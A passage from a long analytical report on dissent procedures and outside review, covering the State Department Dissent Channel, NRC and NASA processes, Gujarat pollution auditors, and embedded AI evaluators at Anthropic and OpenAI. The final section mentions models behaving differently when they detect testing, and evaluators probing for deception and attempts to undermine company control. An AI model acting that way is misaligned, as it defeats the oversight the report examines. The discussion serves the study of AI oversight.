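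Her best evidence comes from the people who built the channel. In The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel* (2017), she recounts that William Macomber, who led the department's reforms, said the right to dissent was very important but added, "we want to keep it in the house." Thomas Boyatt, a diplomat whose 1974 warning about American policy in Cyprus went unheeded, saw the channel as a way to defuse tensions. He told POGO that he still stood by his decision to keep his dissent inside the department, though he had once written that the decision haunted him.

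Gurman named her 2011 article on the channel, *The Other Plumbers Unit*, after the "plumbers" whom the Nixon White House used against leaks. In his review, Seth Offenbach found the general argument convincing but noted that she did not explain Nixon's own role in creating the channel or cite his presidential archives. The founders' motives are also not enough to prove her case, because the department could have wanted both to stop leaks and to hear better advice, and a procedure created to manage critics could still help them later.

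It is also unclear whether dissenters would have achieved more without the channel. The statement on Cambodia leaked before the channel existed, and the leak did not stop the campaign. If the channel is meant to keep disagreements secret, it has lately done badly, since the messages on Syria and the travel ban both became public.

Berndt and Holzer defend the channel's influence. They say officials often bring its messages into ongoing discussions, adapt policies or change their timing because of them, and invite dissenters to meetings. A failed dissent may also affect how leaders think about the same problem years later. This is quite plausible, because people seldom change their minds as soon as they hear an objection, and an official who rejected a warning may remember it in a similar crisis.

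Berndt is a historian at the department, and Holzer used to oversee the channel as a member of the Policy Planning Staff. They know the subject far better than most outsiders, but they are describing their own institution. They write that recent messages led to new policies, but those messages are classified, so readers cannot check. Delayed influence is especially hard to test, because almost any later policy change will resemble something somebody once recommended. Gurman is right that the public record shows little direct effect. The files may contain evidence of more influence, as Berndt and Holzer say, but they haven't shown how much.

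### Why the known messages are a poor sample

People are supposed to use the Dissent Channel after they have failed to persuade their colleagues in the ordinary way. This means it receives the hardest cases, so a low success rate is not surprising.

The channel's success rate is a poor measure of how open the department is to criticism. Suppose staff raise 200 serious objections in a year and leaders accept 100 of them in meetings. Staff send nine of the rest through the channel, and one succeeds. The channel's success rate is one in nine, even though leaders accepted 101 of the 200 objections. Now suppose fear keeps everyone quiet except nine people who use the channel, and one of them succeeds. The rate would be the same.

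Officials have disagreed for decades about what a decline in use of the channel means. In 1984, when use had fallen sharply, the head of the Foreign Service told Bird that the decline might represent "the success of the system", since staff could express their views in other ways. Reinertson blamed fear of retribution. The number of messages cannot show which explanation is right. An anonymous survey asking staff whether they had recently held back a serious objection, and why, would help.

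Secrecy makes the sample of dissent messages smaller and less representative. After six months of interviews, Bird could describe just over 20 of the first 123. Outsiders mostly learn of a message because someone leaked it or AFSA gave its author an award. Leaked messages tend to concern controversial subjects, on which leaders are least likely to give way, while awards tend to go to the authors of messages that other diplomats admire. As with red teams, outsiders may never learn of quiet successes or bad objections.

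Berndt and Holzer call some of the early dissents "quite prescient", including ones on Zaire and the Soviet economy. They do not say how many turned out to be mistaken, which is an important omission given Team B's errors.

In 2018, after a lawsuit, the department released many dissent messages and replies that were at least 35 years old. Researchers could take every released message from a given period, hide the outcomes, and have people judge whether each warning was specific and whether the reply addressed it. Other people could then check what happened and whether policy moved in the dissenter's direction. This would miss objections that nobody filed, but it would come closer to a success rate than a handful of famous stories does.

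### Reprisals and weak penalties

Purcell's case shows how an embassy can punish a dissenter without firing him. In 1976 he told his ambassador that Communists did not control Australia's trade unions, a conclusion his colleagues disputed. The embassy held his annual labour report for more than a month, then sent it to Washington with a note disowning it and a rival report. After Purcell used the Dissent Channel, he received the lowest performance rating of his career. A new ambassador asked for his transfer, and he took early retirement at the end of 1977.

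In 1978 the Foreign Service Grievance Board ruled that Purcell's use of the channel had been "entirely appropriate" and that the embassy had penalised him for it. The board removed the poor ratings from his file, but this did little for him because he had already left the service. It refused his request to put letters of reprimand in the files of those responsible, noting that both ambassadors were political appointees and had no performance files.

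The second confirmed case involved Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland and a sister of President Kennedy. In 1994 two of her subordinates used the channel to oppose a visa for the president of Sinn Féin, the political arm of the Provisional IRA. The inspector general found that she had retaliated against them, and Secretary of State Warren Christopher formally reprimanded her. She kept her job, and the department never published the inspector general's report.

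POGO found little sign in the public cases that anyone who retaliated faced serious consequences. This affects more than the people directly involved, because everyone else in the department can see how the rule works in practice. Diplomats also compete for promotion under an "up or out" system, which forces them to leave if they don't rise within a set time. A supervisor can therefore harm someone without openly breaking the rules. A slightly cool evaluation or a dull posting may be enough, and would be very hard to prove as retaliation.

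But dissent has not usually ended careers. Gurman writes that the department dismissed remarkably few users of the channel and promoted many to senior positions. Boyatt lost his Cyprus desk job within days of his dissent but later became an ambassador. The inspector general did not substantiate the two most recent formal complaints POGO learned of, from 2014 and 2015. Because the inspector general's office does not separately track complaints about the channel, outsiders cannot calculate how often reprisals occur.

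### The channel in 2026

In July 2025 the department added "fidelity" to the criteria it will use to promote diplomats until 2028. Diplomats must now show that they align themselves and their teams "quickly and completely" with the administration's priorities, and resolve uncertainty "on the side of fidelity" to their leaders, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *State Department Changes Core Precepts* (2025). In Fox News' *Rubio-run State Department dumps Biden-era DEI hiring criteria, replaces with 'fidelity'*, a senior official defended this as common sense, saying that diplomats must faithfully represent their country abroad.

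The official is right that diplomats have to carry out lawful policies they dislike. But they can do so and still give frank advice beforehand, and the new criterion could easily discourage that advice. In *Fidelity, Dissent, and Hypocrisy* (2026), Rohit Nepal takes the criterion as an instruction to suppress one's expertise and fall in line. He is an AFSA vice president speaking for one side of a labour dispute, but he identifies a real problem. Although the channel's rules forbid a supervisor to mark someone down for a dissent message, the supervisor could give the same person a low score for fidelity without mentioning the message.

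AlterNet quotes a Politico report of "a pervasive sense of fear at many posts", much of it a fear of voicing even basic disagreements. AFSA surveyed its active members between 19 August and 19 September 2026 and received 1,061 responses. In AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026), some respondents say that reports from abroad must reflect Washington's political views and that unwelcome news goes unreported. Others worry about political appointees checking on them online. These complaints resemble Hydle's account of Saigon in 1967.

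The survey cannot show how common this is, because members chose whether to respond and unhappy ones may have been more likely to. AFSA's summary also gives no percentage for members who said they were pressured to change their reporting. But even a few embassies that filter out bad news could mislead the people making decisions about a war.

The channel still formally exists. The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), a manual chapter dated April, says embassy staff may use it "without fear of pressure or penalty". A September rule on public statements exempts messages sent through the channel from advance review.

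The most recent large dissent to become public was in March 2025, when more than 700 people signed a message urging Secretary of State Marco Rubio to stop dismantling USAID, the foreign aid agency. The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable* reported it while the organisers were still collecting signatures. The administration went ahead with the dismantling. AFSA later gave an award to ten officers who had submitted the message, and one of them said that Rubio had publicly denied it existed, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

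Encouragement from department leaders may not be enough to revive the channel. Blinken promoted it and added a separate route for policy ideas, but a former official recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) that few employees took part, and had heard that managers were probably discouraging junior staff. It is unclear how many people have used the Dissent Channel since the USAID message. Berndt and Holzer's yearly average ends in 2017, and POGO found that the department did not publish the number of messages. The department could publish a yearly count and the share of messages answered on time without revealing names or secrets.

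## Dissent procedures that require a ruling: the nuclear regulator and NASA

The State Department must reply to dissenters but doesn't have to rule on their objections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, and the space agency NASA must examine an objection and rule on it. POGO found such resolution procedures mostly at agencies whose staff disagree about technical questions. These procedures take longer than reporting mechanisms and require more of senior managers, but POGO considers them much more likely to produce identifiable changes.

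### How the nuclear regulator handles a dissent

The NRC created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. Employees and contractors can use it to challenge almost any settled position of the agency, normally after informal discussion has failed. A directive from the NRC (2023) sets out the steps as they stood before a revision in 2026:

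1. The dissenter fills in a form describing the agency's position, what is wrong with it, what could happen if the agency keeps it, and the alternatives. The form also asks how urgent, complex and important for safety the issue is.
2. A programme manager checks that the issue qualifies and may bring the two sides together to settle it informally.
3. If that fails, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list the dissenter may supply. Members should have no authority over the dissenter and, as far as possible, no part in forming the disputed position.
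4. The panel and the dissenter agree on a short written summary of the issues. The panel then reads records, interviews people and reports its conclusions.
5. A senior manager decides, gives reasons in writing and assigns any follow-up work.
6. A dissatisfied employee can appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, the agency's top career official, whose ruling is final. Contractors cannot appeal.
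7. Once the case closes, the dissenter can ask the agency to publish the file, with or without his or her name. Management has the last word on publication.

The agreed summary helps keep the panel from replacing the dissenter's question with an easier one. In *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, which draws on a workshop of former NRC officials, Lutz and Cole (2025) recommend adding a step like this, although the directive already required it. Either the agency was not following its own rule or the former officials had forgotten it.

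The NRC's procedure is weakest at the decision, because the manager who decides normally heads the office that produced the disputed document and can reject the panel's recommendations. According to POGO, the Department of Energy modelled its procedure partly on the NRC's but added a requirement that managers get a senior official's approval before departing from the panel's recommendations. The NRC could easily copy this. Its appeal serves a similar purpose, but only if the dissenter has the energy to pursue it.

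A dissenter who wants to stay anonymous can file through a manager, but in a small technical field, colleagues may recognise who is making the argument.

### Objecting to a draft

In 2006 the NRC added a second procedure, the Non-Concurrence Process, for documents still in draft. An employee reviewing a document can refuse to agree to it and explain why on a form. The form goes with the document to the people who approve it, and to the commissioners if the document is for them. A directive from the NRC (2020) tells managers to adjust their schedules where they can and not to hold the objector responsible for any delay.

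Only people involved in reviewing a draft can file a non-concurrence. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the regulator, explains in *Chillin’ at the NRC* that an inspector who had no part in an inspection report would have to wait and file a Differing Professional Opinion. Someone whose non-concurrence fails can raise the same objection again through that older process.

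Staff used non-concurrence almost 15 times a year from 2010 to 2018, but filed only about three Differing Professional Opinions a year. POGO suggests that non-concurrence is more popular because it takes less work and applies to proposals. It also gives the objector a better chance of success, since managers can still change a draft without admitting the agency was wrong.

### Slow rulings and small changes

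According to an NRC blog post, staff filed 28 Differing Professional Opinions between 2004 and 2014, and the agency decided 24 of them. The agency makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year, so hardly any led to a formal dispute.

Rulings in most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120. The inspector general's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* had already found that cases could go on for years. Delay matters more when a reactor is running under the disputed decision than when the dispute is about how to interpret a rule. But under the directive, senior officials are to act at once on an objection that appears to involve an immediate danger.

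Under rules revised in 2004, the NRC accepted nine dissenting opinions between May 2004 and the end of 2005 (NRC, 2006). It had closed only two by then, and both led to improvements in its procedures. One concerned mock attacks that test the guards at nuclear plants. Evaluators had focused on whether the guards successfully defended their targets, and the agency planned to give evaluators more ways to identify weaknesses.

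The other dissenter doubted that staff had properly reviewed an analysis of metal fatigue at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. The analysis concerned restraints that stop a broken pipe from lashing about. The panel found the review appropriate but recommended that inspectors look at the restraints again and that the agency improve its method for judging how serious a safety finding is. The dissenter lost the main argument but prompted these recommendations. Counting only the arguments that dissenters win would miss such effects, but including every improvement would make the process look more powerful than it is, since a panel can nearly always recommend clearer guidance.

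An appeal can lead to changes even after the original objection is rejected. In 2019 an employee objected to how the agency handled a reactor fuel issue, lost, and appealed. The executive director wrote that, as a result, the agency had made or would make "several important changes" to its processes. POGO says that policy changes, clarifications and commendations are not uncommon outcomes.

This evidence is not enough to calculate a success rate, because two closed cases are too few and the other examples were reported because somebody thought them worth reporting. But the agency could produce a rate quite easily, because it keeps the file of every closed case for 30 years. In 2002 its executive director told an NRC panel to review all the dissents filed since 1994 and identify those that had made significant contributions. A new review should also count the dissents that changed nothing,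 and have outsiders judge whether any changes that resulted from dissents mattered for safety.

### What happened to the dissenters

Surveys of people who used the two procedures seem to contradict each other, largely because so few people answered them.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, people who had filed a Differing Professional Opinion | 9 of the 12 still at the agency | All 9 said managers heard their views, and 8 felt fairly treated |
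| 2013, people who had used non-concurrence | At least 4 people | 75% said they got a worse performance rating as a result |
| 2015, all staff | Probably most of the agency | 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation |
| 2016, people who had filed a Differing Professional Opinion | Possibly 1 person | 100% reported negative consequences |

The 2016 result has become the best-known figure about the process. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018), then at UCS, examined a leaked page of the agency's internal study of reprisals. Every answer for 2016 was either 100% or 0%, which is certain if one person responds and less likely with each additional person. Lochbaum had heard privately from more than one dissenter who reported negative consequences in the surveys, but they may have answered in different years. An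 agency spokesman told Utility Dive only that some of the questions went to "a small group of staffers".

The 75% figure for non-concurrence comes from at least four people, since no smaller number can produce it. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported it without warning that the group might be tiny. Someone whose rating fell after a dispute may also blame the dispute when there was another reason. But the reassuring survey has a serious flaw too, because the agency asked only dissenters who still worked there and so missed anyone who had left because of how managers treated them.

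The agency-wide surveys are better evidence because nearly 80% of staff typically responded. According to Lochbaum, only 64% of staff in 2015 agreed that people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. A fifth had heard of someone who got a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. These figures measure fear and secondhand reports rather than proven reprisals, but fear of reprisal is enough to keep people quiet.

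According to the NRC's summary of its staff survey, only 15% would be *unwilling* to use the Differing Professional Opinion process, though some accounts say that only 15% were willing. However, 18% thought that using it could affect their careers and 46% were unsure, which leaves about a third who were confident that it would not. The NRC called the first result encouraging and the second a concern, which seems fair. Staff who say on a survey that they would use the process may also not do so in practice.

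Individual cases show what dissenters were afraid of. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who had filed three opinions, wrote in 2017 that managers had kept him out of working groups on subjects in which he was the agency's leading expert. He was describing his own dispute, and managers may have had other reasons. The same year Troy Pruett, who directed reactor projects in one of the agency's four regions, complained that senior executives had described dissents as "nuclear bombs". If executives said such things to a senior manager, junior engineers had little reason to expect a better reception.

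The agency's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* says that the executive director chose to act on seven of the internal study's nine recommendations. One result was a plan for neutral fact-finding when someone alleges retaliation, and the 2023 directive lists a procedure for such complaints. However, the human resources office runs that procedure and may have helped with the personnel decision in dispute.

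### Faster rulings in 2026

In March 2026 the NRC greatly shortened both procedures. The 2024 ADVANCE Act had required it to keep the effect of dissents on its schedules proportionate to the dissents' importance for safety, and a presidential order had required broader reform. The table compares the times given in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

| Procedure | Before, in business days | New goal, in business days |
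|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 (historical time taken) | 11–15 |
| Differing Professional Opinion | 135 (goal, not always met) | 11–21 |

A review can be much faster without being less thorough. Panel members used to do this work on top of their normal jobs, and under the 2023 rules they had 75 business days to report. Someone who gave a case one day a week would have spent 15 days on it, or three weeks of full-time work. Under the new rules, reviewers will work on nothing else until they finish. In two trials, the agency completed non-concurrences in 7.5 business days on average. But two cases are little evidence of how long a hard one would take, and neither was a Differing Professional Opinion. A panel that needs new calculations or an expert from a national laboratory may not get them in a month.

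A bigger worry is the new screening tool, which ranks each dissent by its importance for safety and gives the important ones more staff and attention. This makes sense for a quarrel about wording. Former officials told Lutz and Cole that trivial cases had taken up disproportionate effort, and that some dissenters only wanted their view on record. But people often dissent because they think the agency has underestimated a danger. Lawrence Criscione, an NRC risk engineer, believed the agency was ignoring the threat to a reactor downstream of a large dam. If the people who score a concern like his share the view he is challenging, they will probably score it low and review it quickly.

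The form already asks dissenters to rate the safety significance of the issue. When their rating is much higher than the agency's, an engineer from the dissenter's own list could repeat the screening. This would add little work if the caseload stays near its current level. The executive director, Mike King, now reports ten or fewer cases a year for both procedures combined, down from about 18 a year between 2010 and 2018. As at the State Department, the decline could mean that staff settle more disagreements informally or that they are more afraid to dissent.

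The NRC is revising 47 regulations under the presidential order. One NRC staff paper proposes changes that would cut direct inspection hours at operating reactors 38% from current levels, and its drafters considered a non-concurrence while preparing it. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked for every dissent about the reforms and management's responses. They could do so because the procedures produce a written answer to each objection. Such requests may displease dissenters who wanted to keep the matter inside the agency.

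### NASA after Challenger and Columbia

In 1987, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, NASA set up an anonymous safety reporting system. An employee or contractor mails a concern to an outside firm, which removes anything that could identify the author and passes the rest to NASA's safety officials. People had used the system at least 808 times by July 2020, or almost 25 times a year. Investigators close a case only when all the corrective work is complete, which has usually taken 9 to 18 months for non-critical issues. Anonymity probably protects people better than a rule against reprisals, because managers cannot punish someone they cannot identify. But reports go by post, so the system is not much use during a two-week space flight.

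In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers could not tell how bad the damage was, so they tried to get the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the official inquiry, counted three separate requests for pictures. Mission managers looked for an official requirement for the images, found none and did not pursue them. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The board concluded that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe.

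The engineers were worried but needed pictures to find out whether the worry was justified, so they did not yet have a finished objection. A procedure that begins with a well-argued written statement would not have helped them much, and a panel could reasonably have ruled that they had not made their case. People in this position first need a right to obtain evidence, so that they can develop an objection for a panel to rule on.

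After the accident, NASA created a dissent procedure that covers any "substantive disagreement with a decision or action" that someone thinks is against the agency's interests. A manager's refusal to request photographs would qualify. The two sides jointly write up the facts they agree on, along with each side's position and recommendations. The responsible manager then decides, and the dissenter can appeal up to the head of NASA. In an emergency, both sides can argue their case orally.

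NASA usually puts the disputed decision on hold in the meantime. Managers may go ahead anyway, but they must acknowledge the dissent and accept responsibility for the risk. This is a sensible compromise because it prevents one objector from stopping a whole programme and managers from later claiming that nobody objected.

A June 2006 dispute among NASA's leaders illustrates this principle. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery before engineers had redesigned part of the foam on its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections at the flight readiness review and decided to launch. Both men recorded their disagreement but accepted the decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely in July, but that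 does not prove Griffin right, since even a launch with a one in twenty chance of disaster would usually end well.

It is hard to say how well the procedure works for less senior staff. Nigel Packham, a NASA safety manager, told POGO that at least two disputes had reached the head of the agency, and that he had helped with two cases that took between four and seven months. NASA has no central collection of dissents, because managers settle them at the lowest level they can and the records stay scattered among its centres. This may make disputes easier to settle, but NASA cannot easily learn from them or notice when engineers at different centres are worried about the same part.

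### Why technical disputes are easier to rule on

Two engineers who disagree about a cracked pipe usually both want the reactor to be safe, and they accept many of the same tests. Someone outside their office can check their calculations, and an inspection may settle the disagreement. The dissenters who wrote the Blood telegram and their superiors in Washington had less in common. Even if both sides had known about Kissinger's secret diplomacy with China, no panel of experts could have told them how to weigh it against the killing of Bengalis.

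Whether a panel should rule on a dissent also depends on who has the right to decide the question. Voters elect a president partly to choose among competing values, and a panel of career officials that overruled such a choice would be taking over the president's job. Ruling on a technical question, such as how quickly metal fatigues, doesn't raise this problem. In July 2025 hundreds of current and former NASA employees protested against cuts to the agency's budget and staff in an open letter called the Voyager Declaration. A three-person technical panel could have judged which missions the cuts endangered, but not whether the government should spend the money on something else.

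Many safety disputes mix the two kinds of question. In 2006 Griffin and his critics largely agreed that foam might come off the tank, but they disagreed about whether to accept the risk. The NRC's proposed radiation rules would replace the requirement that companies keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. Experts can examine what low doses do to the body, but what counts as "reasonably" achievable also depends on how much money society should spend to prevent a small chance of cancer.

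A panel can still help with such a dispute if it separates the technical questions from the policy ones. It could rule on the evidence, state how uncertain the answer is, and leave the acceptable level of risk to officials who have to defend their choice in public. The dissenter should have a say in which questions count as policy, because otherwise a manager who is losing the technical argument can call the whole dispute a matter of policy.

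## Outside review and who chooses the reviewer

At the NRC and NASA, the people who rule on a dissent work for the agency whose decision is in dispute. An outside reviewer has no promotion to lose there, but may depend on the organisation under review for fees, access or future work. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India. When factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, the auditors reported more honestly and the factories polluted less. The outsiders who now review AI companies are less independent than those auditors were, because the companies chose them, decide what they may see and can remove parts of what they publish.

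### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed this arrangement.

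The old system had strict rules. The regulator certified each audit team and recertified it every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But people in the business said that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, estimated that a thorough audit should cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses.

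The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, in which a lottery matched each plant with an auditor. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for real measurements. An independent agency repeated some of their readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that the chance of such a "back-check" was 20%. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

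The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the agency repeated a sample of readings at those plants too and found that 29% of the audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from bringing in more honest people.

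A separate survey, about six months after the last audit visit, found that average pollution had also fallen by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new system, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. This is rare evidence that outside review can pass all three steps of the test, from a sound finding to a different decision.

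Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, nobody can say how much the lottery contributed compared with the higher fees or the back-checks. They do have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The back-checks may have been powerful even though they were infrequent. If an auditor falsified ten readings and each had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one check would be

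1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The Gujarat auditors mostly had to measure pollution and report it truthfully, and another person with the same equipment could check their readings. A reviewer judging whether an AI model is safe could be honest and still be wrong.

### Nuclear operators inspecting one another

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own industry. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades but shares them with the heads of the member companies, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each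 Other*, because another serious accident anywhere could have ruined every operator.

The institute can be effective when it takes its criticism to a manager's superiors. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result, before the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. The shutdown surely also helped to get the board's attention.

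American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in 2000 than in 1980, and ran for much more of the year. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. Every operator joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. INPO's inspectors have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

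Peer inspectors understand the work, and companies may speak more openly to them if the results stay private. But electricity companies in the 1980s mostly served their own regions and lost little by showing a visitor how they ran a plant. AI companies compete for the same customers and try to keep their methods secret, so they would be much less willing to let a rival's engineers inspect their work. They have turned to small outside organisations instead.

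### METR at Anthropic

AI companies have used outside testers for several years, and OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before the public gets it, and much depends on the company's own precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deception and would like to do this work, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

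In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, had begun work. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

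METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic. In February 2026, one of Anthropic's risk reports on its models argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the models automating research and development. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the argument rested on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too vague to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had emerged after the model's release.

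Three weeks after the October announcement, METR published a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of the METR staff involved judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI use, though with much uncertainty.

Access to private documents made a difference here. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was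 consistent with its estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower number.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold the company had set as an early warning. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. A company that sets its own threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it has an obvious reason to decide that they haven't, so checking that judgment is a good use of an outside reviewer.

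### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's pledge by also promising outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

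The nonprofit laboratory Transluce published its terms, which confirm NPR's account. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models and their raw written reasoning, selected safety tests, and many past transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

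METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Apollo Research has a broader task, which it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A team of six will spend four months studying OpenAI's models in training, in tests and in use inside the company, looking for signs that the models try to undermine the company's control over them.

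The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers make the models safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful to OpenAI, but people outside the company shouldn't rely on it as a check, as they might on a public assessment. Mowshowitz calls all four organisations good choices and is glad that OpenAI started the programme without being forced to, although he agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

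OpenAI's pilot is too new to judge by its results. Transluce was only due to begin in early December, and Apollo will still be working in 2027. After their six weeks, Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

### Whether any decision changed

So far, outside reviews have most clearly affected what companies write. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that two of its Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage, and both the company's report and the review were revised several times as METR asked for more evidence. After the dispute over the February 2026 report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. These corrections matter because executives may rely on the same reports when deciding what to release. But in both cases Anthropic kept its main conclusion, and METR agreed with it.

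Connecting a review to a release or a training run is harder. In September 2026, for example, Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", but METR's report on faster research came out in November, so it cannot have prompted him. Private conversations with METR may have influenced him earlier. As with the Dissent Channel, outsiders can't tell private influence from no influence. A company could make a reviewer's influence much easier to judge by publishing each recommendation with the company's response and the date.

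METR's record also doesn't show what would happen if it found a serious danger. The company loses nothing by agreeing that a risk is low, but it could lose a great deal of money if METR found a model too dangerous to release. Both sides would then have more reason to argue about evidence, wording and redactions.

### How the arrangements compare with Gujarat

The table compares Gujarat's new system with the two AI arrangements whose terms are clearest.

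| | Gujarat's new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | A lottery assigned the auditor | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves the individual staff |
| Pay | Fixed fee from a central pool | METR accepts no money from AI companies, but uses their models free | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access | Three visits a year to measure pollution | Similar to an employee's | A few models and selected records for six weeks |
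| Publication | Report went to the regulator | Public report, after Anthropic's redactions | Public report, after OpenAI's redactions and with no results on internal-only models |
| Back-checks | 20% chance, unannounced | None announced | None announced |

The AI evaluators are the most financially independent of the companies they review. METR is funded mostly by donations, and refuses those made by or at the direction of employees of leading AI companies. It therefore avoids the main problem in Gujarat, where reviewers could lose fees by criticising a company. But it could still lose access to the leading companies, which would leave it with much less to report. A company that wanted a gentler reviewer could invite someone else the next year.

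Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a harsher version of this argument. He thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside.

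Gyges wrote this before METR's team had started at Anthropic. METR's reviews count against the idea that it is merely friendly, since an organisation trying to please Anthropic would hardly have pointed out that the company had miscounted a survey. But people who share offices, friends and worries with those they review can be honest and still overlook the same things, so METR could be financially independent of Anthropic yet intellectually part of the same insular group.

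A company could let a body with no stake in the result choose among qualified reviewers, including some who doubt the company's basic approach to safety. Choosing strangers or opponents is not necessarily the remedy, as Team B showed. Anthropic sensibly requires evaluators to have expertise and independence, and says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but it decides who meets these conditions.

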